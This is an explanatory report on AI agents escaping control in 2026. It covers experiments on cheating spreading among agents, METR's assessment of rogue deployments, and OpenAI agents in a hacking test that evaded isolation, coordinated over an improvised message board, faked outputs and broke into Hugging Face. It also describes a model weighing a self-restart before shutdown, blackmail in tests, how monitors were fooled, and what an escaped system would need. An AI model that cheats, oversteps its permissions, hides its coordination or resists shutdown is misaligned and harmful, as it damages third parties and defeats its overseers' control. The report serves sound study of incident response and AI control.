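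Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents never did. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. On one problem, where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

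Two rough estimates of k, the average number of new cheaters that each cheater causes, are both above 1, but neither is a sound measurement. The first uses the rise from 11% to 30%, which is growth of about 1.4 times per round. The second uses an agent's six neighbours, of whom about 4.5 on average were free to cheat. If having a cheating neighbour raises each one's chance of cheating by 42 percentage points, a cheater produces about 1.9 more.

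The main problem is that many agents cheated without copying anyone. The planted cheater had six neighbours, so in the first round it could have directly influenced at most 3% of the other active agents, but 11% cheated. Elsewhere, Vaid found that 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. These agents are like the stray neutrons in Fermi's pile, which kept the count above zero even when the reaction could not sustain itself.

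A made-up calculation shows why this matters. Suppose 20 of a network's 191 active agents cheat in every round for their own reasons, and each cheater leads 0.75 others to cheat in the next round. Starting from 21, the number of cheaters would rise to 36, then 47, then 55. That is 29% of the agents, almost exactly what Vaid observed, even though k is only 0.75, which is below 1. The number of cheaters would eventually level off at about 80.

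To measure k, researchers would need to run matching networks without a planted cheater, record which new cheaters had copied whom, and track how long an agent keeps cheating once it starts. They would also need to run the networks for more rounds to see whether growth levels off. The value of k would vary with the model and the task. On a second problem, all 3,055 responses followed the rule even with a cheater in the network, which suggests that k was close to zero there.

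Vaid's programmers also rarely reach a situation where every honest answer fails. To predict how cheating would spread in a real company, somebody would have to measure how often agents there meet such problems and how often they read each other's work. Even then, this k would describe how a habit spreads among agents the company is already running, not growth in the number of agents or the machines they run on.

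### Means, motive and opportunity inside the companies

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried to assess resistance, spread and oversight together. It asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored the models. METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

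On means, or what the agents could do, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that they completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. For one test, a METR researcher wrote 16 good plans and 16 bad ones for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, and 80,000 Hours reports that the company's best models could barely tell which were good.

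Motive concerns whether agents would try to escape oversight. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. On one very hard programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. An agent like this might take extra computing power simply because it had used up its allowance. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

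A model's opportunity to misbehave depends on the company's defences. METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model. He disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort, and Anthropic fixed problems as he found them. But the monitors would have caught him almost at once if they had been able to read his notes, as they can read the reasoning that current models write down. He estimated that a hostile model taking many actions would be caught within days, or weeks at most.

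METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR based this judgement on many kinds of evidence, but did not observe an agent starting a rogue deployment.

METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn from the exercise without the public learning of it. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, but they could remove private information, and METR flagged a removal only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment.

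The conclusion is also out of date. METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably more robust within months, and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. Its October investigation at Anthropic examined the speed of research, so it does not replace that second round. If time horizons have doubled every 3.6 months, they have grown about fivefold since March. But the agents' main weaknesses in March were stealth and judgement, which time horizons hardly measure.

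### Whether the tests predict anything

METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, which include many of the experiments described here. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is also cautious, rating the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive, based on two studies with very conspicuous threats. In one of them, the model could keep its goal only by acting harmfully. Neither study looked for less obvious behaviour, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources over a long period.

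Models also often recognise when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret. Concordia AI saw this frequently in its shutdown tests and advised caution in reading the results. In Anthropic's blackmail test, models may have behaved better when they thought they were being tested. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it had said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it had said it was a test.

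Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In a third of the runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro did not comply at once, it had considered whether the shutdown warning was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compare this to an escape room in which a player is told that taking the key will end the game, and assumes the real challenge is to take it anyway. So we can't correct a test score for recognition without knowing how the model interpreted the test. Building tests from real developers' sessions is a partial solution. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were less likely to recognise these as tests than ones built from standard tasks.

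Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, checked whether small tests predict failures in larger ones. They used 29 sets of tasks to score 13 models for motive, capability and ability to evade monitoring, and multiplied the three scores. They then ran the models through 400 longer simulated cases, counting a failure when a model both reached a harmful objective and got past the monitor. The correlation between models' scores and their failure rates was 0.84, but with only 13 models the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95. When they compared individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57. This is useful evidence that the small tests measure something consistent. But the longer simulations were artificial too, so it does not show that either kind of test predicts behaviour in ordinary use.

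Observing agents at work avoids some of these problems. In October 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported a case disclosed by OpenAI in *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启*. An internal OpenAI model working as a researcher's assistant read in a conversation that a system update would shut it down. It considered setting up an outside job to restart itself, but dropped the idea. It then saved handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption, and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new system.

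Nobody had staged this or asked the model to keep itself running. A conscientious human assistant might have done much the same, and the model told the researcher about the interruption. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the behaviour did not amount to misalignment, but added that a model that plans for its own shutdown could make other incidents more serious.

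## What happened when agents left their test environment in 2026

The OpenAI model that prepared for its own shutdown told a researcher what was about to happen, but in July 2026 hundreds of other OpenAI agents worked together for days without anyone at the company realising. They were being tested on their hacking skills, and to cheat on the test they got around their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

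We can treat the episode as a race in which people had to notice the agents, understand what they were doing and stop them before the agents could find each other, reach the internet and break in.

### From the first note to the public admission

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began during training, two months before the attack. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note asking whether other agents had it. OpenAI meant most of its agents to work alone, and many to work offline, but they shared a service for installing software and began to use it as a message board. By 26 May, some had reached the internet. At about the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access, but the activity continued.

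OpenAI had a good chance to stop the agents on 27 June, according to its technical report. A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using the message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the shared service, and staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and started a fresh copy on 6 July, which also erased the messages. The people leading the response still did not realise how important the message board was, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

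By 8 July, the agents were back on the internet and exchanging messages again, even though the first board had been erased. OpenAI had trained the main model involved during the weeks when that board existed, and later found that the more serious kinds of unapproved communication had become more common over one of the training runs. Early on Saturday 11 July, agents extracted internal data from Hugging Face, and that afternoon they began running their own commands on its servers. Hugging Face locked them out on Monday 13 July.

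Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company knew by then that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were or which model they used. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating after an alert about unusual activity in its own systems, and on 20 July it connected that activity with the attack. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted its models' involvement on 21 July.

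### Where the time went

The intervals in the table come from the times in OpenAI's technical report, though only the day of Hugging Face's lockout is known. "Break-in" means the first extraction of internal data, at 04:38 Universal Time on 11 July.

| From | To | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| First note between agents, 12 May | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 68 days |
| Staff notice some of the activity, about 26 May | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | About 54 days |
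| Earlier alert, 27 June | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 22 days |
| Messages resume, 8 July | Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July | 2.5 days |
| Break-in, 11 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out, 13 July | 2 to 3 days |
| Break-in, 11 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 8 days |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | Staff begin stopping the tests, 19 July | 5.5 hours |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI's admission, 21 July | 5 days |

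OpenAI took 68 days from the first detectable sign to intervene effectively. Even counting from when messages resumed in July, it took 11 days, and the agents needed only two and a half days to reach Hugging Face.

Nearly all of the delay came before anyone tried to stop the agents. Staff began stopping the tests within five and a half hours of the alert on 19 July. If a similar alert had come when messages resumed on 8 July and staff had responded as quickly, they would have begun stopping the tests more than two days before the break-in. The agents succeeded because people learned of the problem late and, on 27 June, misjudged what they had learned, not because the agents were too fast to stop. In this respect, the case resembles Wiener's bottle factory much more than the Slammer worm.

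The first tests were stopped five and a half hours after the alert, too late to prevent agents from taking administrator control of a group of computers in OpenAI's research systems on the afternoon of 19 July. Finding every running version of the model took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but they later found one more version in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

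Hugging Face reacted faster with less information, since it did not know who was attacking. Its detection system, which uses language models to separate real threats from routine noise, detected the intrusion by connecting several signals. The company then had AI agents reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. The attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests this did not reliably happen before.

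OpenAI had a way to detect the agents earlier, called chain-of-thought monitoring, but was not using it on these tests. In this method, an AI system reads the reasoning that agents write down before they act. OpenAI estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The alert would have come by the early morning of 10 July, about 37 hours after messages resumed. That would have left enough time to follow OpenAI's new rules, under which people who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

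The estimate is plausible but probably too optimistic. OpenAI used what it learned from this incident to make its monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved, so they may do less well on something new. The monitors also depend on agents writing down what they intend, as these agents did very openly. Finally, people must act on an alarm. The people who investigated the 27 June alarm correctly identified its source, but the test continued.

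### Recruitment without reproduction

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

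The number of agents posting on the board rose in what looked like runaway growth for the first three hours, then slowed sharply. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted. Going from 1 to 53 takes nearly six doublings, or one every 31 minutes. At that rate, about 2,800 agents would have posted within six hours, but only 76 had. The doubling time in the second three hours was nearly six hours.

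The growth slowed because it drew on a limited supply of agents. OpenAI itself had launched the agents on the board, and they typically came across it while looking for a way around a task they could not solve. OpenAI was running at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so only a small percentage joined. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible because the weakness that the agent has to use does not let it in. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join.

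So if anything corresponded to fuel, it was agents with a hopeless task and plenty of computing time left. OpenAI unknowingly supplied more by launching further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, many of which joined.

k, which here is the average number of agents that each agent brought in, can't be calculated from these figures. Agents that found the board had usually been searching the shared service anyway, so they may not have needed recruiting. Agents had also started the earlier board in May and a less popular one a few hours before the main one, so new boards could apparently appear whenever enough stuck agents shared a service. Membership might have grown simply because stuck agents kept arriving, even if each brought in fewer than one other on average. Vaid's experiments on cheating had the same problem.

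Participation in the attack spread more contagiously. Early on 11 July, about a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part in efforts against Hugging Face. Then one agent showed that it could extract data from the company, another repeated the result, and participation rose above 90% within hours. The investigators counted 533 agents on the board in that period, and few were left to join until new ones arrived.

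Unlike a worm such as Slammer, these agents depended on computers that OpenAI controlled and paid for. OpenAI could cut off their access by ending the tests, and eventually did. The incident is therefore poor evidence about whether agents could reproduce outside the company that runs them, but much better evidence that a company can unintentionally supply enough agents for a large, coordinated attack.

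In the spring, METR had judged that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not hide a large one from an active investigation. The incident fits that judgement fairly well. More than a thousand agents cooperated without permission, and for weeks nobody investigated closely enough. Once OpenAI investigated seriously, it soon shut the activity down.

### What ended the attack

The biggest drop in activity may have been a lucky accident. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once. All eleven agents that the investigators had identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that something outside the agents' control ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13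 July, and OpenAI stopped the tests six days later.

The agents that remained after the mass stop continued the attack. They collected more of Hugging Face's credentials during 12 July and copied some of its private source code early on 13 July, almost a day after the stop. A model that tracked only the number of agents would have shown the danger falling sharply before some of the worst damage occurred.

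On 19 July, agents running a different model found material left in the shared service from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the original agents was therefore not enough to make the system safe again. The earlier activity had made the service easier to attack, unlike a wildfire, which burns the fuel a second fire would need.

### What the agents were trying to do

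The attack earned the agents nothing. Each agent in the test had to retrieve a hidden code to prove that it had broken into a program. Within hours, agents on the board had found a way to produce the right code for any task without breaking in. But they concluded from the test's published description that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the code. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the codes and received full marks.

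The agents spent days trying to learn about the scorer or interfere with it, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to look for clues. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 were interested in the scorer, and 89 also hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. Many had no clear idea how the break-in would help.

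This is strong evidence for the modest argument about Russell's coffee-fetching robot. The agents kept looking for ways around obstacles, including rules, without needing any long-term ambition. It is weaker evidence for a drive to survive, because some agents deliberately ended their own runs, or risked crashing them, so that others could learn from the result. One agreed to do so after others pressed it, even though it had a very large allowance left. Many of the volunteers had already concluded that they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose, as they saw it. Still, an agent that valued its continued operation for its own sake would have been unlikely to agree to such experiments.

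The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset under cover of the break-in. These reservations rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

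More than 7% of the transcripts also contain output that agents had faked, though every example the investigators found was a small, obvious test. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer and seldom wrote about deceiving people. That is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but a record falsified to fool a machine can equally mislead people who rely on it to find out what agents have been doing.

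### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine the period from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). The formal scope started on 26 June, but nearly all of their data came from 7 July or later. They could not investigate the message boards that appeared during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, how the behaviour arose, or whether better safeguards would have prevented it. OpenAI's handling of the incident was also out of scope.

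Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They had far more material than they could read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. They caught their assistants making mistakes and could not rule out that the assistants had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though the investigators say they note every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

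The counts of agents and messages are probably accurate, since the investigators estimate they had records of a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Hugging Face's account also confirms the main events on its side. But OpenAI is the only source for most of what happened before and after that week, for why its staff responded as they did, and for the claim that its new monitoring would have worked.

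Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in 2026 involving their own agents, and Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards at companies other than OpenAI. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The July incident was therefore not unique, but outsiders can't calculate a rate because they don't know how many runs went well or how many failures nobody reported. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. It also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models and examine the training data. Wijk and colleagues could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model, and their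 investigation did not cover the role of training.

### A warning shot?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", as does Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, in Planned Obsolescence. The label fits in that the incident revealed a danger while doing limited harm. It showed that agents can now cooperate to break out of a test and into a real company's systems, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its customers use.

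However, the conditions were unusual because OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products, partly to measure the models' full hacking ability. In later experiments, it found that the instructions and software it gives to customers could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. The warning therefore applies most directly to AI companies' own research, where such safeguards are often missing. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI evidently agrees, since it is also changing how it trains its models.

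OpenAI had seen signs of the problem in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but the phrase can also make it sound as if the first warning came in July.

### A normal accident?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable, even with excellent management, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that small faults can combine in ways nobody foresees or quickly understands, and tight coupling means that each step leads to the next so directly that people have little time or room to intervene. Perrow thought society might need to redesign or abandon some of these technologies.

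The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that society may reasonably accept some accidents because people learn from them, citing the Morris worm of 1988 as a precedent. Five weeks after that outbreak, officials announced an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, which started with four part-time workers. Building a wider network of such teams took more than fifteen years, mostly because people had to learn whom to trust. The paper argues that governments should focus on building a similar network for AI agents instead of banning whole categories of experiment.

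Perrow's idea of complexity fits July well. A service for installing software became a message board, and after responders fixed the weaknesses they knew about, agents that had learned to use such a board made another. His idea of tight coupling fits poorly, because for weeks OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time without damaging anything. Events became tightly coupled only around 11 July, when hundreds of agents were acting on each discovery within hours. The accident was not inevitable, since someone on call could have ended it on 27 June.

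Hugging Face, the victim, learned the truth from OpenAI on 20 July, a week after the lockout. The essay also overstates this delay by having the truth emerge weeks later in a conference talk.

### Negligent engineering?

Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on the safety of critical systems, blames negligent engineering. Much in OpenAI's own account supports her. The agents had shared credentials for a service that connected supposedly separate runs. OpenAI already used reasoning monitors on much of its other work, but not on a test that asked highly capable models to hack. Staff who saw warning signs in May had no clear rule for passing them on. After repairing the service, OpenAI restarted the tests in July without understanding what the agents had been using it for.

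In OpenAI's defence, it had tested the isolation, and the agents got through it by combining previously unknown flaws. Whether the company was negligent also depends on what a careful laboratory would have done at the time, and the outside investigators were not allowed to assess its safeguards. But OpenAI could have run the monitors or stopped the test on 27 June without knowing about the flaws. Poor engineering and poor procedures best explain why the agents had so long to act.

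Careless isolation doesn't explain why the agents acted as they did, and it would not have mattered much if the agents had stopped at the first barrier. A laboratory that only repairs the gaps in its isolation may still train models that look for new ones.

### A weedwhacker strapped to a dog?

The computer scientist Cal Newport attributes such incidents to unpredictable plans combined with powerful tools, and compares the result to a weedwhacker strapped to a dog. In this comparison, the dog means no harm, and the sensible response is to take the weedwhacker off.

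Some of the evidence supports him. The agents' messages do not read like the work of a single brilliant mind. Fortune (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that most of the 17,600 actions in the attack failed. The agents interfered with each other, misunderstood how the test was scored, and spent days on a break-in that could not improve their results.

But after these failures, the agents tried other routes to the same goal, divided the work, and passed their notes to agents with more time left. A dog would do damage wherever it happened to run, whereas these agents concentrated on anything that might help them pass the test. The remedy is also harder than Newport's image suggests. OpenAI had not given the agents internet access in this test, so taking away a tool helps only if the agents can't get it back.

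### Hype?

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published an argument that alarming accounts of AI serve the companies that build it. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert and hacker, similarly told Straight Arrow for *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's admission was mainly publicity and only secondarily an apology. He said that if he had committed such a crime, lawyers would have written his statement, not marketing staff.

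The tone of OpenAI's admission partly supports him. The company described the incident as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", included a chart of recent models' hacking performance, and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. A reader could easily be more impressed than alarmed. Calling the event unprecedented also draws attention away from the ordinary mistakes that allowed it.

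The attack itself can't be explained as hype, because Hugging Face had reported it publicly and to law enforcement before anyone connected it with OpenAI, and the outside investigators worked from more than a thousand transcripts. The incident has also set OpenAI back. The company paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing to release, and in late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

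## Whether an escaped system could be stopped: exercises and feasibility studies

OpenAI ended the July activity by stopping its own tests on computers it controlled. That suggests people could stop an escaped system by switching off the machines they own. This works when they know where the system is running, one operator controls all the hardware, and no copies exist elsewhere. For example, an engineer could stop the overnight software tester by shutting down a single rented server, as long as the tester hadn't yet copied itself.

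OpenAI controlled the hardware, but it still needed ten days after its alert to find and shut down the last running version of the main model. If copies had been running on other companies' servers, someone would have had to find those servers and then persuade or compel each owner to act.

### What an escaped system would need

To keep running, an escaped system would need its weights (the large files of numbers that make up a trained model), chips that can run them, and electricity. It would also need money or stolen computing power, and a way to regain access when people close its accounts. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, written for METR in November 2024, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes considered how agents might meet these needs and spread. They found no decisive barrier, but this was a judgement about what capable future agents could do rather than an experimental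 result.

Some of these needs have since become easier to meet. Anyone can download a capable open-weight model, so an agent running one doesn't need to steal the model's files. The July agents broke into a real company. Palisade Research has tested agents that it told to copy themselves onto machines with suitable chips, and it built a simulator from the results. Live in the Future reports that in the simulator's best case, Claude Opus 4.6 produces 13,000 copies within twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper bound because its agents did not have to find the machines or get past intrusion detection.

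Money still looks like a weak point for an escaped system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls the ability to pass identity checks crucial for using ordinary financial services. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes a Claude agent that needed a phone number to open an online account during a hacking exercise. The agent tried and failed to get money to pay for a number, but completed the registration another way.

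Companies rarely publish what their largest models need to run, so any estimate of how many copies an escaped system could support has to rest on assumptions. Suppose that:

- the model fits on one server with eight AI chips;
- the server rents for $20 an hour;
- it can run 20 agents at once, because chips can process many conversations together.

| Computing available | Servers | Agents running at once |
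|---|---|---|
| $5,000 of rental, spread over a week | 1 | 20 |
| $100,000 of rental, spread over a week | 29 | 580 |
| $1 million of rental, spread over a week | 297 | 5,940 |
| 1% of a data centre with 100,000 chips, stolen | 125 | 2,500 |

On these assumptions, the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would need 35 servers, which would cost $16,800 a day. If each server could run only five agents, the cost would be $67,200 a day. At 10 kilowatts each, 35 servers would use about as much electricity as 300 American homes. Someone would probably notice that much power being used in a garage, though not in a large data centre.

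With 20 agents to a server, each agent costs a dollar an hour. A population of agents that pays for its own servers can keep growing only if the average agent earns more than that. This is very little for a competent programmer, but Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing in METR's test. An agent using a stolen account avoids the cost, at least until the account's owner sees the bill.

### Three last resorts

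If copies of an escaped system had spread through many countries, people might not be able to find and shut down every server in time. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the policy research organisation RAND, examined three extreme responses. Vermeer chose them because the United States could conceivably carry them out alone, quickly and worldwide. He assumed that the system was spreading around the world, posed an imminent and catastrophic threat, and could survive without human maintenance.

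One response to an escaped AI is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion's electromagnetic pulse would induce high voltages in wires and could destroy electronics on the ground. But the pulse exceeds three quarters of its peak strength only over an area of roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, so data centres might survive while the power grid around them failed. People would lose electricity and communications they might need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike.

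Another response is to shut down the internet, and Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing:** The companies that run the internet's backbone could stop announcing routes to their networks. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and there is no published list of them.
- **Names:** The operators of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, could switch off its central servers. Nine of the twelve operators have their headquarters in the United States. But other machines keep copies of the records, so most lookups would work for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
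- **Cables:** Crews could disconnect the places where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest, along with key groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic. More than a thousand smaller ones would remain, as would satellites and companies' private networks.

Shutting down the internet would also disrupt payments, traffic control, public safety and industrial machinery. At best, it would confine the AI, and people would then have to remove it without being able to coordinate online.

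Slowing the internet could still help even if nobody can shut it down completely. At a tenth of the normal speed, sending a large model's files to a new server could take 11 hours instead of just over one, which could lengthen the system's doubling time considerably.

Vermeer's remaining response is to release specialised AI tools. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power that the rogue system could otherwise use. "Hunter/killer" AI would find and delete copies of the rogue system. It could run on whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to find computing power wherever it could. But a tool under tight human control might be too constrained to defeat the rogue system, and one independent enough to do so might itself escape. Vermeer considers such tools more promising than the other two responses, but highly speculative.

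Vermeer concludes that existing methods are unlikely to work reliably against a system that has already spread worldwide, so governments should plan together in advance and concentrate on prevention. That seems right for his scenario, but he assumes the AI already has most of what it would need to win. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and says they would probably be better where people can identify specific targets. An escaped system would presumably occupy only a few dozen servers early on, and his pessimistic conclusion does not apply to that stage.

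### Rehearsing the decision

Officials might also disagree about what was happening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour role-play called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times in 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US government officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior national security advisers.

When the game opened, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. By then, the agents were spreading worldwide and taking over factories, for unknown reasons.

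Participants most wanted to know who had attacked, because the responses they favoured for each suspect were incompatible. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They also looked for steps that made sense in every case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

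Participants in the exercise found that they lacked basic information and tools. They did not know which robots and control systems were in use across the country, or whether anyone could shut down only the dangerous ones. One group pointed out that the AI might have compromised the phone and computer networks they would use to coordinate. Some participants wanted to encourage the public to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Their ideas for attacking the AI ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. A month after the findings appeared, Vermeer, who helped run the exercise, argued against using these weapons.

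The concern about attribution proved realistic. Hugging Face did not learn whose agents had attacked it until a week after locking them out. In the exercise, the organisers told participants the answer after a week.

IST ran tabletop exercises in April and June 2025 about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes such an exercise, in which participants first received ambiguous intelligence about an incident and then saw signs of foreign interference. According to IST, the exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind the abilities of current and near-future models. The exercises are weaker evidence for that conclusion than the July incident, because IST's account doesn't give the number of participants or any of their decisions, and because the designers of a role-play decide how capable the AI is.

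For the same reason, RAND's game could not show whether agents would spread across the world. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second half, but the scenario had already given the agents control of systems everywhere. Role-plays are better evidence about people than about AI agents. If experienced officials don't know whom to call or what they can switch off, that is a real gap, however unlikely the scenario. RAND plans to repeat the game with new capabilities, such as a way to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing those runs with the earlier ones could show which capabilities change people's decisions.

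### Plans that could save time

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies and governments had no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The lack of a threshold was part of the problem with OpenAI's response to the alarm on 27 June. The paper recommends that AI developers agree in advance who decides what, hold regular drills, and prepare ways to contain a system quickly. It also recommends that governments define loss of control, track computing resources, protect whistleblowers, and consider requiring companies to report incidents.

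IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, warning signs have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents outside tests, or several research findings that point to the same warning sign. IST placed the summer 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute at Level 2. A scale like this saves time in an emergency only if each level commits somebody to a particular action.

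In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) first asks whether people could regain control at all. If they could not, an emergency plan is useless, and the only remedy is to change the world beforehand so that recovery is possible, even if "extremely costly". For example, engineers could build robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation, and power stations that staff can always shut down by hand. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post about similar proposals from RAND, points out that such defences would also help against people who deliberately misuse AI.

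Among recoverable incidents, Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents from adversarial cases, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control. He recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, because the danger usually ends once people disconnect the systems. For adversarial cases, he recommends a series of increasingly severe measures that officials authorise one at a time and keep in place until they are confident that the threat has gone. These range from measures that affect at most one facility to shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, with consequences for billions of people. As a rough rule, he would use a measure only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measure would cause.

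He also distinguishes between containing a system and removing it. If people lift the restrictions while hidden copies remain, the incident can start again, much as leftover material let agents back in at OpenAI on 19 July.

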